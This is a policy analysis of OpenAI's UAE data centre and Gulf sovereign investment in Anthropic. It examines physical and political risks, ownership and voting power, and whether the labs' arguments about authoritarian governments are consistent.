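The government's most drastic option would be to seize the hardware. OpenAI could not physically prevent this, though it could try to delete the weights or withhold the encryption keys first. The government could then run other companies' models, including open Chinese ones, on a very large number of working chips. But it would probably lose its supply of new American chips and spare parts, and with them much of its AI industry. Seizure would therefore make sense only if relations with Washington broke down severely or the government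 believed it needed the computing power immediately.

Cutting the electricity would be easier and could look like a technical fault. OpenAI might move its foreign customers' work to other sites if it had spare capacity, but ADNOC and the government depend on processing inside the country. The November agreements make a threat to cut the power less credible, because Abu Dhabi's own services could be among the first to stop.

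Pressure for access is more plausible, because the government could apply it quietly. It might order the operator to hand over a customer's data, give a security agency special access or cut off a user it disliked. OpenAI and Oracle run the cluster, which gives some protection, but their local staff have to obey Emirati law. Some safeguards rely on the host's security services. For example, Patel and colleagues recommend regular contact with Emirati intelligence agencies to stop insiders from stealing models. This may keep out foreign spies but would do little against the Emirati government. OpenAI also couldn't count on G42, which is building the cluster, to resist a government demand, because Sheikh Tahnoon chairs the company.

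Abu Dhabi could also wait until contracts come up for renewal and then ask for better terms. By that time, OpenAI might have many customers who depend on the site. Eitel warned of "immense long-term leverage" if American companies came to rely on Gulf energy to train their models. At present, that is a greater danger for the industry than for OpenAI, which says it will train in the United States. The cluster's $30 billion cost is also less than 5% of the value of OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments.

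Washington also has leverage. G42's licence exemption expires in April 2027 unless BIS extends it. Chips become outdated within a few years, so an owner that wants to keep a site competitive will need new ones from Nvidia.

### The Iranian strikes

Most of the 2025 debate concerned China, but Gulf data centres are at risk of physical attack as well as theft. In March 2026 Iranian missiles and drones hit two Amazon facilities in the UAE and one in Bahrain, in retaliation for American and Israeli air strikes. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

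Stargate UAE is also an obvious target. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened it and showed a map of its supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had been attacked.

State-backed companies kept building the campus during the war, after taking steps to protect their workers, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But six people told Reuters that the government was revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, and four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, missile and drone interceptors, electronic jamming, and additional backup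 power and cooling. They might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains.

Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a decision or how much the changes would cost. Its sources expected the first phase, Stargate UAE, to go ahead at its current site with some added protection. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details. OpenAI reported "good progress".

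Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official now at the Middle East Institute, called hardening such infrastructure "vitally necessary" and described the war as an "economic earthquake" for countries that had presented themselves as safe havens. Soliman's argument that operators can move work elsewhere now looks too optimistic, because Amazon, which has data centres around the world, had not fully restored its regional services after six months. Emirati customers who require local processing would have even fewer alternatives.

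Dispersing the data centres would help with some of this, because an attacker would have to hit many smaller sites. It would also suit OpenAI's plan to use the UAE for inference, which is easier than training to divide among sites. But it would make the security arrangements harder to check, since inspectors would have to visit data centres all over the country, some underground and possibly next to military systems. OpenAI would also depend on the Emirati armed forces to defend its computers.

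## Anthropic's money from Abu Dhabi and Qatar

Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf states are mostly financial. It has sold shares to MGX and QIA, but unlike OpenAI it has not announced a data centre in the region. In 2024 it turned down Saudi Arabia and let an Abu Dhabi fund buy shares from another shareholder. In 2025 it decided to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar itself.

### The 2024 sale of FTX's shares

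The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought shares in Anthropic for $500 million in 2021. After FTX went bankrupt, the managers of its estate put the shares up for sale to repay its customers. By March 2024 the stake was 8% of Anthropic, according to The Block, and was worth more than $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. The proceeds went to FTX's estate, not to Anthropic.

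Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, took no part in the sale itself but could challenge potential investors. They told the bankers they would not accept Saudi money. An unnamed source said Anthropic executives had cited national security, according to Newsio's *Anthropic privately rules out Saudi Arabia as potential investor* (2024), a copy of a CNBC report. But the Amodeis did not plan to challenge other sovereign wealth funds, including Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, according to the same article. National security alone doesn't obviously explain the difference, because American officials were also worried about Abu Dhabi's technology links with China.

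Later that month FTX's estate agreed to sell most of the stake to about two dozen institutions for $884 million. The largest buyer was ATIC Third International Investment Company, which Mubadala wholly controls. It agreed to pay $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, or about $30 each, according to Binance (2024), which relayed CoinDesk's account of the court filings. FTX had paid the same amount for the whole stake three years earlier.

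Mubadala's $500 million was about 57% of the $884 million. The institutions were buying between half and all of an 8% stake, so Mubadala's part was between 2.3% and 4.5% of Anthropic at the time. In July 2024 Damac, a private Dubai property group, bought about $50 million of FTX's Anthropic shares, according to Al-Monitor's *What Anthropic’s record $81 billion IPO means for Gulf investors* (2026).

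Semafor later wrote that Anthropic had initially ruled out the region's money on national security and moral grounds, but CNBC had reported only that it refused Saudi money. Abu Dhabi was already able to become a shareholder in 2024, though its money went to FTX's creditors and did not finance Anthropic's models.

### The July 2025 memo

In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a Slack message that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without this money Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier".

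Amodei called the benefit to dictators "a real downside" and said he was "not thrilled about it". He also conceded that the investment would give an authoritarian government "some soft power" over the company, according to The Intercept. He expected accusations of hypocrisy, which he dismissed as a "Comms Headache".

Amodei also set limits, according to Victor Tangermann's article about the leaked messages for the technology site Futurism. Anthropic would take Gulf money but would not build AI infrastructure in the Gulf, because Amodei thought it "dangerous" to give authoritarian governments the hardware. He did want to sell AI services there, which he considered a "pure positive" as long as Anthropic built no data centres in the region and enforced its acceptable use policy, the rules on what customers may do with Claude.

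These limits cover what Anthropic builds and sells but don't cap how much of the company a Gulf fund may own. They also come from an internal message, so Anthropic's management could change them without announcing it.

### The investments

Gulf state funds have since bought shares in at least four funding rounds. The amounts below are totals for each transaction, because the funds' own contributions are not public.

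| Date | Gulf investor | Transaction | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | QIA | $13 billion funding round | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | MGX and QIA | $30 billion funding round | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | MGX and QIA | $65 billion funding round | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | MGX | $93.5 billion stock market listing | Roughly $1.5 trillion |

Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* describes QIA's May purchase as a repeat investment. MGX had a more prominent role than QIA in the February round, which it co-led. According to Varghese, MGX already held Anthropic shares by then, which would mean it had made an earlier purchase that the table doesn't show, but The Intercept dates MGX's first investment to the February round.

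MGX said the May round would pay for more computing capacity for Claude and for research on safety and on how models produce their answers. MGX was therefore funding Anthropic's growth, which Mubadala's purchase from FTX had not done, though Anthropic would presumably have spent any investor's money in much the same way.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each in November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Investors had bought 1.127 billion shares by the time the offering closed, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to take (Anthropic, 2026). About $2 billion of the money went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

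MGX bought more shares in this offering, but not in the $26 billion private sale that Anthropic held at the same time. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) lists the buyers in the private sale as Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners.

### How much of Anthropic MGX owns

MGX has not published the size of its stake. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price of $97.17 on the first day of trading, according to Varghese. This means the stake was worth about $20 billion more than MGX had paid for it, so its total value was at least that much.

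AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the offer price. At $97.17 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. MGX's gain alone equals 1.1% of that value, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of the company, or about 206 million shares.

In *Anthropic goes public*, Vonk (2026) cautions that the $1.5 trillion figure is a press calculation and depends on which shares one counts. In *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, Dina (2026) reports a value of $1.6 trillion at $88.91 a share, counting shares that Anthropic may still have to issue. Both figures imply about 18 billion shares, so the choice between them makes little difference here.

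The true stake depends on what MGX paid:

| Average price MGX paid per share | Total cost | Value of the stake at $97.17 | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Almost nothing | $20 billion | 1.1% |
| $24 (a quarter of $97.17) | $6.7 billion | $26.7 billion | 1.5% |
| $49 (half) | $20 billion | $40 billion | 2.3% |
| $65 (two-thirds) | $40 billion | $60 billion | 3.4% |

The second and third rows are the most plausible. The February valuation was 22% of the company's value at the end of the first trading day, and the May valuation was 55%. Anthropic had issued new shares in the meantime, so its share price had risen somewhat less than those percentages suggest. A stake bought mostly in February would therefore be close to 1.5%, and one bought mostly in May would be a little above 2.3%. For the last row to be right, MGX would have had to spend $40 billion on Anthropic alone.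 That is hard to believe because its first fund raised $49 billion and had already invested in 14 companies, though MGX can also invest outside the fund.

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%. MGX's stake was much smaller, comparable to those of the venture capital firms Menlo and Lightspeed, which each held about $25 billion of stock at the offer price. 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, ranks MGX among Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders.

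Before the listing, The Intercept judged that the UAE's stake was probably small and its influence limited, because MGX had invested late. The stake is small as a percentage but very large in dollars. When the shares fell to $88.91 on the second day, MGX's paper gain shrank by at least $1.7 billion.

Abu Dhabi may own more of Anthropic through Mubadala, if Mubadala kept the shares it bought from FTX. Its percentage would be lower than in 2024, because Anthropic has since issued many new shares. The size of QIA's stake isn't public either, so the total owned by Gulf states could be well above MGX's share.

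### Votes and board seats

The shares give MGX very little formal power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before the listing, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public and other ordinary investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
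| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, to help balance profit against its public mission. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. A general shareholder vote decides the other three, and the founders hold a majority of that vote, so all the other ordinary shareholders together could not elect a director against the founders' wishes.

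Suppose MGX owns 2% of Anthropic, all of it in Class A. Amazon and Google hold 28% of the company in shares with no general vote, so MGX would own about 2.8% of the rest. It would have about 1.4% of the general vote, or less if some of its older shares are in Class N.

The share classes differ by the holder's role, not nationality, so a foreign state's fund that owns Class A shares can vote them just as an American investor can. Neither MGX nor QIA has a known board seat, veto or special access to Anthropic's technology, so on the public evidence these are passive investments. But large investors in private companies often negotiate contractual rights, such as access to financial information, that would not be visible from the share classes.

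Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic as long as they stay, and that they can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over once enough founders have left, but doubts that it works as an AI safety body. That would be a weakness in Anthropic's governance, but it would not give control to a minority investor from Abu Dhabi.

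Anthropic also had to warn investors about political risks. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the warnings about China, including that the US government might restrict Anthropic's dealings with Chinese customers and users, and that the Chinese government might limit access to American models in return. Anthropic also warned that competitors in less regulated places could develop AI faster. These are mostly risks to its sales and competitive position, and they don't depend on who owns its shares. Zhou's newsletter covers Chinese technology, so the summary might have left out any warning about Gulf shareholders.

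### How the listing changes the funds' leverage

The listing gives Anthropic less control over who owns it. In 2024 the founders could object to a Saudi buyer, but now anyone can buy Class A shares on Nasdaq, including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund. US rules generally require investors to disclose a holding once it exceeds 5% of a class of voting shares, and a stake as small as MGX's is probably below that threshold. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a Gulf fund could gain more voting shares by buying from one of Anthropic's partners, although the founders would keep their majority.

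The listing also makes Anthropic less dependent on any one investor. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand around the time of its filing, according to Mowshowitz. Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and the private sale. In about a month, it raised more than $100 billion, which was Amodei's low estimate in 2025 of all the capital available in the Middle East.

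About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Anthropic can pay these without further investment from MGX, so MGX would have little leverage if it threatened to stay out of the next round. OpenAI, which was still private and seeking Emirati money that month, was in a weaker position.

Anthropic's longer-term commitments are much larger, at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. They include $417 billion in future leases listed in the October filing, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). If revenue grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, it may have to raise money again. But it could then sell shares or bonds to thousands of investors, whereas in 2025 it depended on a few that could each invest a very large sum.

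MGX could instead threaten to sell its shares. It holds at least 206 million, equal to about 18% of the number sold in the listing, and selling them quickly could push the price down. That would hurt employees who hold stock and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. But MGX would also lose money on the shares it had not yet sold, and early investors usually have to wait some months after a listing before selling. The threat would therefore not be very credible, though a quieter suggestion that MGX might reduce its stake could still get management's attention.

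A contract could give a Gulf fund more leverage than its shares do. Zinner notes that Anthropic's suppliers have rights, such as those that apply if it fails to pay rent, though there's no evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure the company. MGX and its partners own Aligned Data Centers and have committed another $5 billion to expand it. If Anthropic rented space from Aligned, MGX would have some of a landlord's power over Anthropic, even if the building were in the United States.

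### Data centres and sales in the Gulf

Based on public evidence, Anthropic has kept to Amodei's limit on data centres. It has no known site of its own in the Gulf. Opening one in the UAE would be harder for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because the July 2026 US rule did not exempt Anthropic from chip licences.

Amodei's condition, as Tangermann quotes it, covers only what Anthropic itself builds, but Claude can also run in data centres that other companies build. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, and the July rule lets all three import chips into the UAE without a licence. If one of them ran Claude on those chips, the model's weights would be in the country.

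Less is known about Anthropic's sales in the region than about OpenAI's. G42 and MGX appear to use Claude, but the terms aren't public, and Anthropic declined to comment to The Intercept. Anthropic has announced nothing comparable to the agreements OpenAI signed with Abu Dhabi's government and state companies in November. Anthropic bans majority Chinese-owned companies but has no known equivalent ban on companies owned by Gulf governments, which are restricted mainly by its acceptable use policy.

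Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that Claude had helped with missile and influence projects in the UAE, Iran and Yemen, according to an Al-Monitor headline. The disclosure does not implicate the Emirati government, but it shows that Anthropic looks for harmful uses in the region and is willing to name an investor's country when it reports them. It also shows that Anthropic's safeguards did not stop all of these uses in advance. A government agency with a legitimate account could be harder to catch, because a request to sort complaints from the public can look very similar to a request to sort messages from dissidents.

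## Whether the labs' reasons are consistent

People who call the labs inconsistent may mean that two of the labs' policies contradict each other, so nobody could carry out both. They may mean that the reasons for one policy also count against the other. Or they may mean that the labs are insincere and don't believe the reasons they give. The second charge could be true without the third, just as a doctor who smokes can sincerely tell her patients to stop, although her reasons also count against her own habit.

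Neither lab has strictly contradicted itself. A company can consistently support keeping chips out of China while selling shares to Abu Dhabi or running an American-controlled data centre there. To contradict itself, a lab would have to break something like a promise to take no money from authoritarian governments, and neither is known to have made one. Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024, but that decision covered only one sale.

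Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah who generally agrees with Anthropic about chip controls on China, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's stake in the company suggests its arguments against authoritarianism reflect "a cynical policy position". He may be right, but inconsistency alone doesn't prove insincerity, since people often sincerely hold principles they fail to apply to themselves.

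Whether Anthropic's reasons count against its Gulf deals depends on which reasons one takes:

| Reason for keeping chips from China | Does it count against a data centre in the UAE? | Does it count against an Emirati shareholder? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labs could overtake American ones | Only if Chinese companies can use the chips | No |
| A close race would lead both sides to neglect safety | Only if Chinese companies can use the chips | No |
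| Authoritarian governments could use AI for repression on a new scale | Yes | To some extent, if the profits or influence strengthen the government |

Amodei explained the concern about a close race to ChinaTalk, saying that if the United States and China were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep pushing the technology forward. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 paper that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations. It also cited a test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a technique for getting around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for American models. None of this applies to an Emirati fund that buys shares, and its money could even lengthen the American lead.

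The concern about repression is much broader. Amodei wanted democracies to set the terms for powerful AI partly "to prevent human rights abuses within authoritarian countries", as he wrote in a 2024 essay that The Decoder contrasted with his memo on Gulf money. In January 2026 he wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The May paper says AI might make repression worse because authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch and punish other people, and powerful AI may remove that limit. This could happen in Abu Dhabi as well as in Beijing. Anthropic says it focuses on the Chinese Communist Party because no other regime is as able to use frontier AI this way, which is a good reason to worry more about China but not to disregard the UAE.

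OpenAI has the same problem, because its definition of democratic AI includes preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Both labs therefore need another argument to justify their Gulf deals. Anthropic argues that a ban on everyone had failed and that money is less dangerous than hardware. OpenAI argues that engagement works better than exclusion.

### A failed ban and a two-firm example

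According to Tangermann's *Leaked Slack Messages Show CEO of “Ethical AI” Startup Anthropic*, Amodei blamed Washington in a July 2025 memo for having "failed to prevent" a "race to the bottom" in which companies gained an advantage by getting closer to the Middle East. On this view, it would be best if no lab took part, but a lab that stays out alone falls behind. A lab could therefore consistently support restrictions on every lab and still make deals until they take effect.

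Suppose two labs are each deciding whether to take Gulf money. The points in this example are invented and measure how good each lab judges an outcome to be. If only one lab takes the money, it gains 3 points by moving ahead and the other loses 3. If both take it, those effects cancel out. Each time a lab takes the money, both labs also lose 1 point because they dislike enriching autocrats.

| | B refuses | B takes the money |
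|---|---|---|
| **A refuses** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −4, B: 2 |
| **A takes the money** | A: 2, B: −4 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by taking the money whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B refuses, and −2 instead of −4 if B accepts. The same is true of B, so both take the money and end up with −2. Both would have preferred a binding ban, which would have given them 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab in this position can ask for a ban and still take the money without contradicting itself, because a ban would bind both labs, whereas refusing the money would not stop the other lab from taking it.

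Let *g* be the advantage a lab gains by taking the money and *h* the harm each time a lab takes it. Each lab does better by taking the money if *g* is greater than *h*, and both prefer a ban if *h* is greater than zero. In the example, *g* is 3 and *h* is 1. If *h* were 4, A would do better to refuse the money, regardless of what B did. The example shows that Anthropic's position can be coherent, but this depends on the values assumed for *g* and *h*.

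The money might also be useful when both labs have it, for instance to pay for safety research. If this benefit were worth more than 2 points to each lab, both would end up above zero and neither would want a ban. Amodei said Anthropic needed the money to stay "on the frontier". This is mostly about keeping up with rivals, so the example fits his argument reasonably well.

The size of the advantage is harder to judge. In 2025 few investors could put many billions into one private company. But Anthropic's listing in November 2026 was the biggest on record, according to Arab News' *Anthropic surges in market debut after biggest IPO on record* (2026). Investors ordered nearly seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Varghese's newspaper, Gulf News. Anthropic expected to keep $117 billion from the listing and the accompanying private sale. Zinner calculates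 that Google's and AMD's purchases replaced $12.5 billion of financing that those companies had already conditionally agreed to provide, so more than $104 billion was additional money.

Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, will fund new data centres in the United States and rent them to Anthropic, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*.

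Amodei could not have counted on any of this in July 2025, and the Gulf money may have helped Anthropic grow large enough to list. But MGX bought more shares in the listing, when plenty of other investors wanted them. Anthropic gained almost nothing from having MGX as the buyer, so the argument for taking Gulf money in 2025 does not justify that sale. Turning MGX away would not have achieved much, because MGX could have bought shares on Nasdaq the next day, though it would have missed some or all of the first-day rise.

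#### Whether one lab's refusal could influence others

The example assumes that A's choice has no effect on B's. Suppose instead that B will take the money unless A's refusal persuades it not to. If A refuses, it gets 0 if B also refuses and −4 if B accepts. If A accepts, it gets −2. Refusing is therefore better for A if the chance that B also refuses is greater than one half.

OpenAI had already taken MGX's money in October 2024, so Anthropic was unlikely to change OpenAI's mind by refusing Gulf money. It might have had more influence on smaller labs or on officials. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some evidence about what happens when one lab refuses. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to drop its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Fortune (2026) reported that month that more than 100 Google workers had asked Google for similar limits on Gemini.

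Anthropic's refusal encouraged staff at one competitor, but the Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI instead, and the State and Treasury departments said they would stop using Anthropic. The refusal also brought commercial benefits. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's app had become the most downloaded on Apple and Android phones and that the company had set a record for sign-ups in one day. One investor, Patrick Hable, expected the dispute to be a "net positive" for the company. Turning down an investor's money might not win the same public sympathy, because customers would be less likely to notice.

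In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related objection to how Amodei talks about AI development in general. He agrees with Amodei about export controls, but criticises him for ruling out stronger action on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. When several labs reason this way, each uses the others' decisions to go ahead as an excuse. In the two-firm example, A loses 4 points by refusing because B accepts.

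The same argument could justify much more than taking money. OpenAI gains computing capacity from its site in Abu Dhabi, so Anthropic could argue that it has to build one there too. Amodei rejects this because he thinks giving authoritarian governments the hardware is dangerous. He evidently believes that the harm outweighs the advantage for data centres but not for investment. A lab therefore cannot decide which deals are acceptable based only on what its rivals do, because it also has to judge how harmful each deal is.

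#### The ban Anthropic asked for

A bigger problem is that the ban Amodei described would not have stopped a Gulf fund from buying shares in a lab. He wrote that Anthropic had pushed against big data centres in the Middle East. Anthropic has no known public proposal for a rule against Gulf investment in labs. The argument about a failed ban is therefore a better defence of building data centres in the Gulf, which Anthropic doesn't do, than of Anthropic's decision to take Gulf money.

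Anthropic could make its conduct consistent with its argument by asking Congress to limit the stakes that authoritarian governments may hold in any leading lab. It could also promise to refuse new money from these governments if its main competitors did the same. It would risk little by promising this, because it could continue as before if competitors declined and would get the outcome its argument implies it prefers if they agreed. Antitrust law might complicate an agreement among competitors to shut out an investor, but Anthropic could still ask for a law. The company is not known to have done either. OpenAI never claimed to want such a ban, so this inconsistency does not apply to it.

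### Money and hardware

Amodei's distinction between money and hardware is stronger. A fund that owns 2% of Anthropic cannot use its shares to run Claude, copy its weights or make it work for a security service, but anyone who controls a data centre can run whatever models they have on its chips. The difference would matter most in a crisis, when Washington could freeze MGX's shares in an American company but the Emirati government could seize chips in Abu Dhabi.

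The distinction also fits Anthropic's stated worry about authoritarian governments "with access to frontier AI systems", since a shareholder doesn't get that access. MGX also can't easily gain control of the company, because the founders can outvote it and MGX has no say over the trust that elects most of the board. According to Zinner, existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote and only have to notify a committee of the board in advance.

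Anthropic's approach to data centres is consistent with the distinction. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity at a campus in West Virginia. Anthropic says on its policy page that it is exploring data centres in "other democratic countries". The temptation to look elsewhere may grow, because, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*, Silicon Valley companies are considering moving some computing abroad and Saudi Arabia and the UAE are competing for it.

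Staying out of the Gulf may not cost Anthropic much. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that computing equipment accounts for most of the investment in a data centre and costs about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labour make little difference. A government would need to offer very large subsidies to change the economics significantly. The Gulf's offer of quick access to electricity is more valuable, because a lab that waits years for a power connection can lose far more than it would save on land.

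#### How money can become hardware

A state can use money to buy hardware, which weakens Amodei's distinction between the two. MGX's $20 billion paper gain on Anthropic equals two-thirds of the expected cost of Stargate UAE. When Amodei wrote his memo, the Emirati government needed American licences to buy advanced chips with its profits. Since July 2026, both the government and G42 have been able to import those chips without a licence. Money and hardware are much easier to separate when export controls stop an investor from buying the hardware. Anthropic has made no known public objection to the licensing change.

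But the profits matter less than this comparison suggests, because Abu Dhabi isn't short of money. Enriching the government does real harm, but likely only a little. The UAE has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States, according to BIS, so a gain of $20 billion adds less than 2% to that. MGX would also have invested in something else if Anthropic had refused its money, so only the difference between the two returns counts. And a lack of money probably doesn't limit surveillance in the UAE.

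Amodei defended accepting that downside by writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle for a business. He is right, but a company could adopt a much narrower rule, such as not selling new shares to funds controlled by repressive governments. Anthropic applied a similar rule to Saudi Arabia in 2024, so it is possible for a company to follow one.

#### How future funding can buy influence

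Influence is a more serious concern than profit. Kurko (2025) reported in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* that Amodei worried the largest investments could come with conditions. In the memo, he proposed to raise as much as possible without accepting such conditions, and then "hold firm if they ask".

The weakness of this plan is that managers who hope for another few billion next year may avoid annoying a fund even if it never asks them for anything. Both MGX and QIA invested in Anthropic more than once, so Anthropic's managers had reason to think about the next round. Repeat investment also has an ordinary financial explanation. According to Varghese, MGX told Bloomberg that buying in several rounds had kept its average price attractive.

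Influence of this kind would show mainly in what Anthropic avoids saying or doing. Its public silence about the July 2026 easing for the UAE is weak evidence of such influence, because Anthropic was also silent about the UAE chip agreement in May 2025, before either fund is known to have bought its shares, and it had other reasons to avoid conflict with the administration. The 2026 listing has made Anthropic less dependent on any single investor, so the risk of such influence was probably greater in 2025 than it is now.

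#### Selling access to models

Amodei's distinction doesn't settle whether Anthropic should sell AI services to these governments, and this is where the company comes closest to contradicting itself. He favoured such sales, but Anthropic says on its policy page that it supports "limiting the ability of authoritarian regimes to develop and deploy" AI. If G42 uses Claude, as internet records suggest, Anthropic is helping a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser deploy AI.

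Anthropic could reply that it wants to prevent repression, not ordinary office work, and that it bans the use of Claude for censorship and disinformation. This is reasonable if the company can tell the two apart. It would be more convincing if Anthropic explained how it checks what customers linked to authoritarian governments do with Claude.

#### What the labs have committed to

Several public commitments would make the distinction between money and hardware more credible. OpenAI takes Gulf money too, so it is fair to ask the same of both labs:

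| Commitment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on how much of the company authoritarian governments may own | None known | None known |
| Publication of what rights Gulf funds received with their shares | None known beyond the general share classes | None known |
| A rule against data centres in authoritarian countries | No firm public rule, though it says it is exploring sites in democracies | None; it plans to train models in the US but runs them in the UAE |
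| A list of requests it would refuse from a Gulf investor | None known; the memo has only a general plan to "hold firm" | None known |

Anthropic had a clear point of refusal in its dispute with the Pentagon. Its contracts prohibited the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and it had built safeguards against both into the models. When the Pentagon demanded permission for "any lawful purpose", it was therefore clear what Anthropic would have to give up. A similar statement for investors could rule out building a data centre in the Gulf in return for funding, giving a fund special access to models, or changing the company's position on chip exports.

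Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes it more believable that the company would resist pressure from a Gulf fund. But the Pentagon made its demand in public, and much of the public supported Anthropic. An investor could make its request privately, and outsiders might never learn of the request or Anthropic's reply.

### OpenAI's case for engagement

OpenAI takes Gulf money and uses Gulf data centres, so it needs a different defence. It argues that data centres run by American companies tie Gulf states to the United States and leave less room for Chinese suppliers. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, also hopes that working with undemocratic governments will make them more liberal.

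This policy doesn't contradict export controls on China, and the two may support each other. In the pessimistic scenario of Anthropic's May paper, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres around the world with older Chinese chips. They can spare those chips because American ones, bought legally, smuggled or rented abroad, meet part of China's demand. If Washington kept American chips from China, Huawei would have fewer of its own to export, and American companies would face less competition in places like the Gulf.

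OpenAI asked Washington to keep its chip controls on China, so it can't consistently argue that engagement is always better than containment. It needs to explain why the UAE is different. One possible answer is that the UAE has no lab close to the frontier and depends on American chips, so Washington can set conditions. That distinction is sensible, but it is based on rivalry and leverage rather than democracy.

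#### Keeping Chinese suppliers out

G42's removal of its Chinese hardware is the best evidence for OpenAI's case. *Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says the US government made the removal a condition of Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42. The change was substantial because Huawei had been an important supplier.

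But G42 gave up the hardware while Washington could still refuse it chips. Its example therefore supports giving countries access in exchange for accepting conditions, and is less useful as evidence of what happens when they get the chips first. OpenAI proposed such an exchange in March 2025, but Altman did not repeat the proposal in the Senate two months later. Now that G42 can import chips without a licence, the main condition left is its April 2027 deadline.

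The break with China was also narrower than OpenAI's argument requires. American pressure removed Chinese equipment from one company's data centres, but the Emirati government kept other ties with China. In December 2025, the Foundation for American Innovation still described China as one of the UAE's major trading partners.

#### Tying the UAE to the United States

CFR compares the Trump administration's policy with the Cold War, when Washington tried to stop nuclear technology from spreading. Now it is spreading American AI technology to keep out China's. CFR leaves open whether this will in fact bind foreign users to the United States. Different evidence would be needed for each part of OpenAI's case:

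| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| American sites keep Chinese suppliers out | Emirati companies turn down Chinese chips when these are competitive | G42 removed Huawei hardware, but Huawei could not then supply comparable chips in large numbers |
| They tie the UAE's foreign policy to the US | The UAE gives up something valuable at Washington's request, such as military cooperation with China | The UAE supported the US in the war with Iran, but had worked with it against Iran for decades |
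| They make the UAE more liberal | The UAE releases political prisoners or allows more criticism, and does so more than similar countries without such sites | Freedom House's score has stayed at 18 out of 100, though Stargate UAE has barely begun |

The dependence is also mutual. The UAE needs American chips, while OpenAI needs Emirati money and has customers whose data must stay in the country. CFR notes that, of the main inputs for AI, the United States has a monopoly only on the design of advanced chips. If Chinese chips catch up over the next decade, the UAE will have a real alternative and Washington will lose much of its leverage, but the UAE will still have the site, the power supply and OpenAI's local business.

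#### Whether engagement fits a policy of promoting democracy

OpenAI described its Gulf partnership as "rooted in democratic values". If that phrase means that the United States and its allies should stay ahead of China, an authoritarian partner that buys American technology can help, just as the Allies of the Second World War included the Soviet Union. But by OpenAI's definition of democratic AI, helping to spread AI through the Emirati government is a risk to be managed, and choosing an American supplier doesn't make that government democratic.

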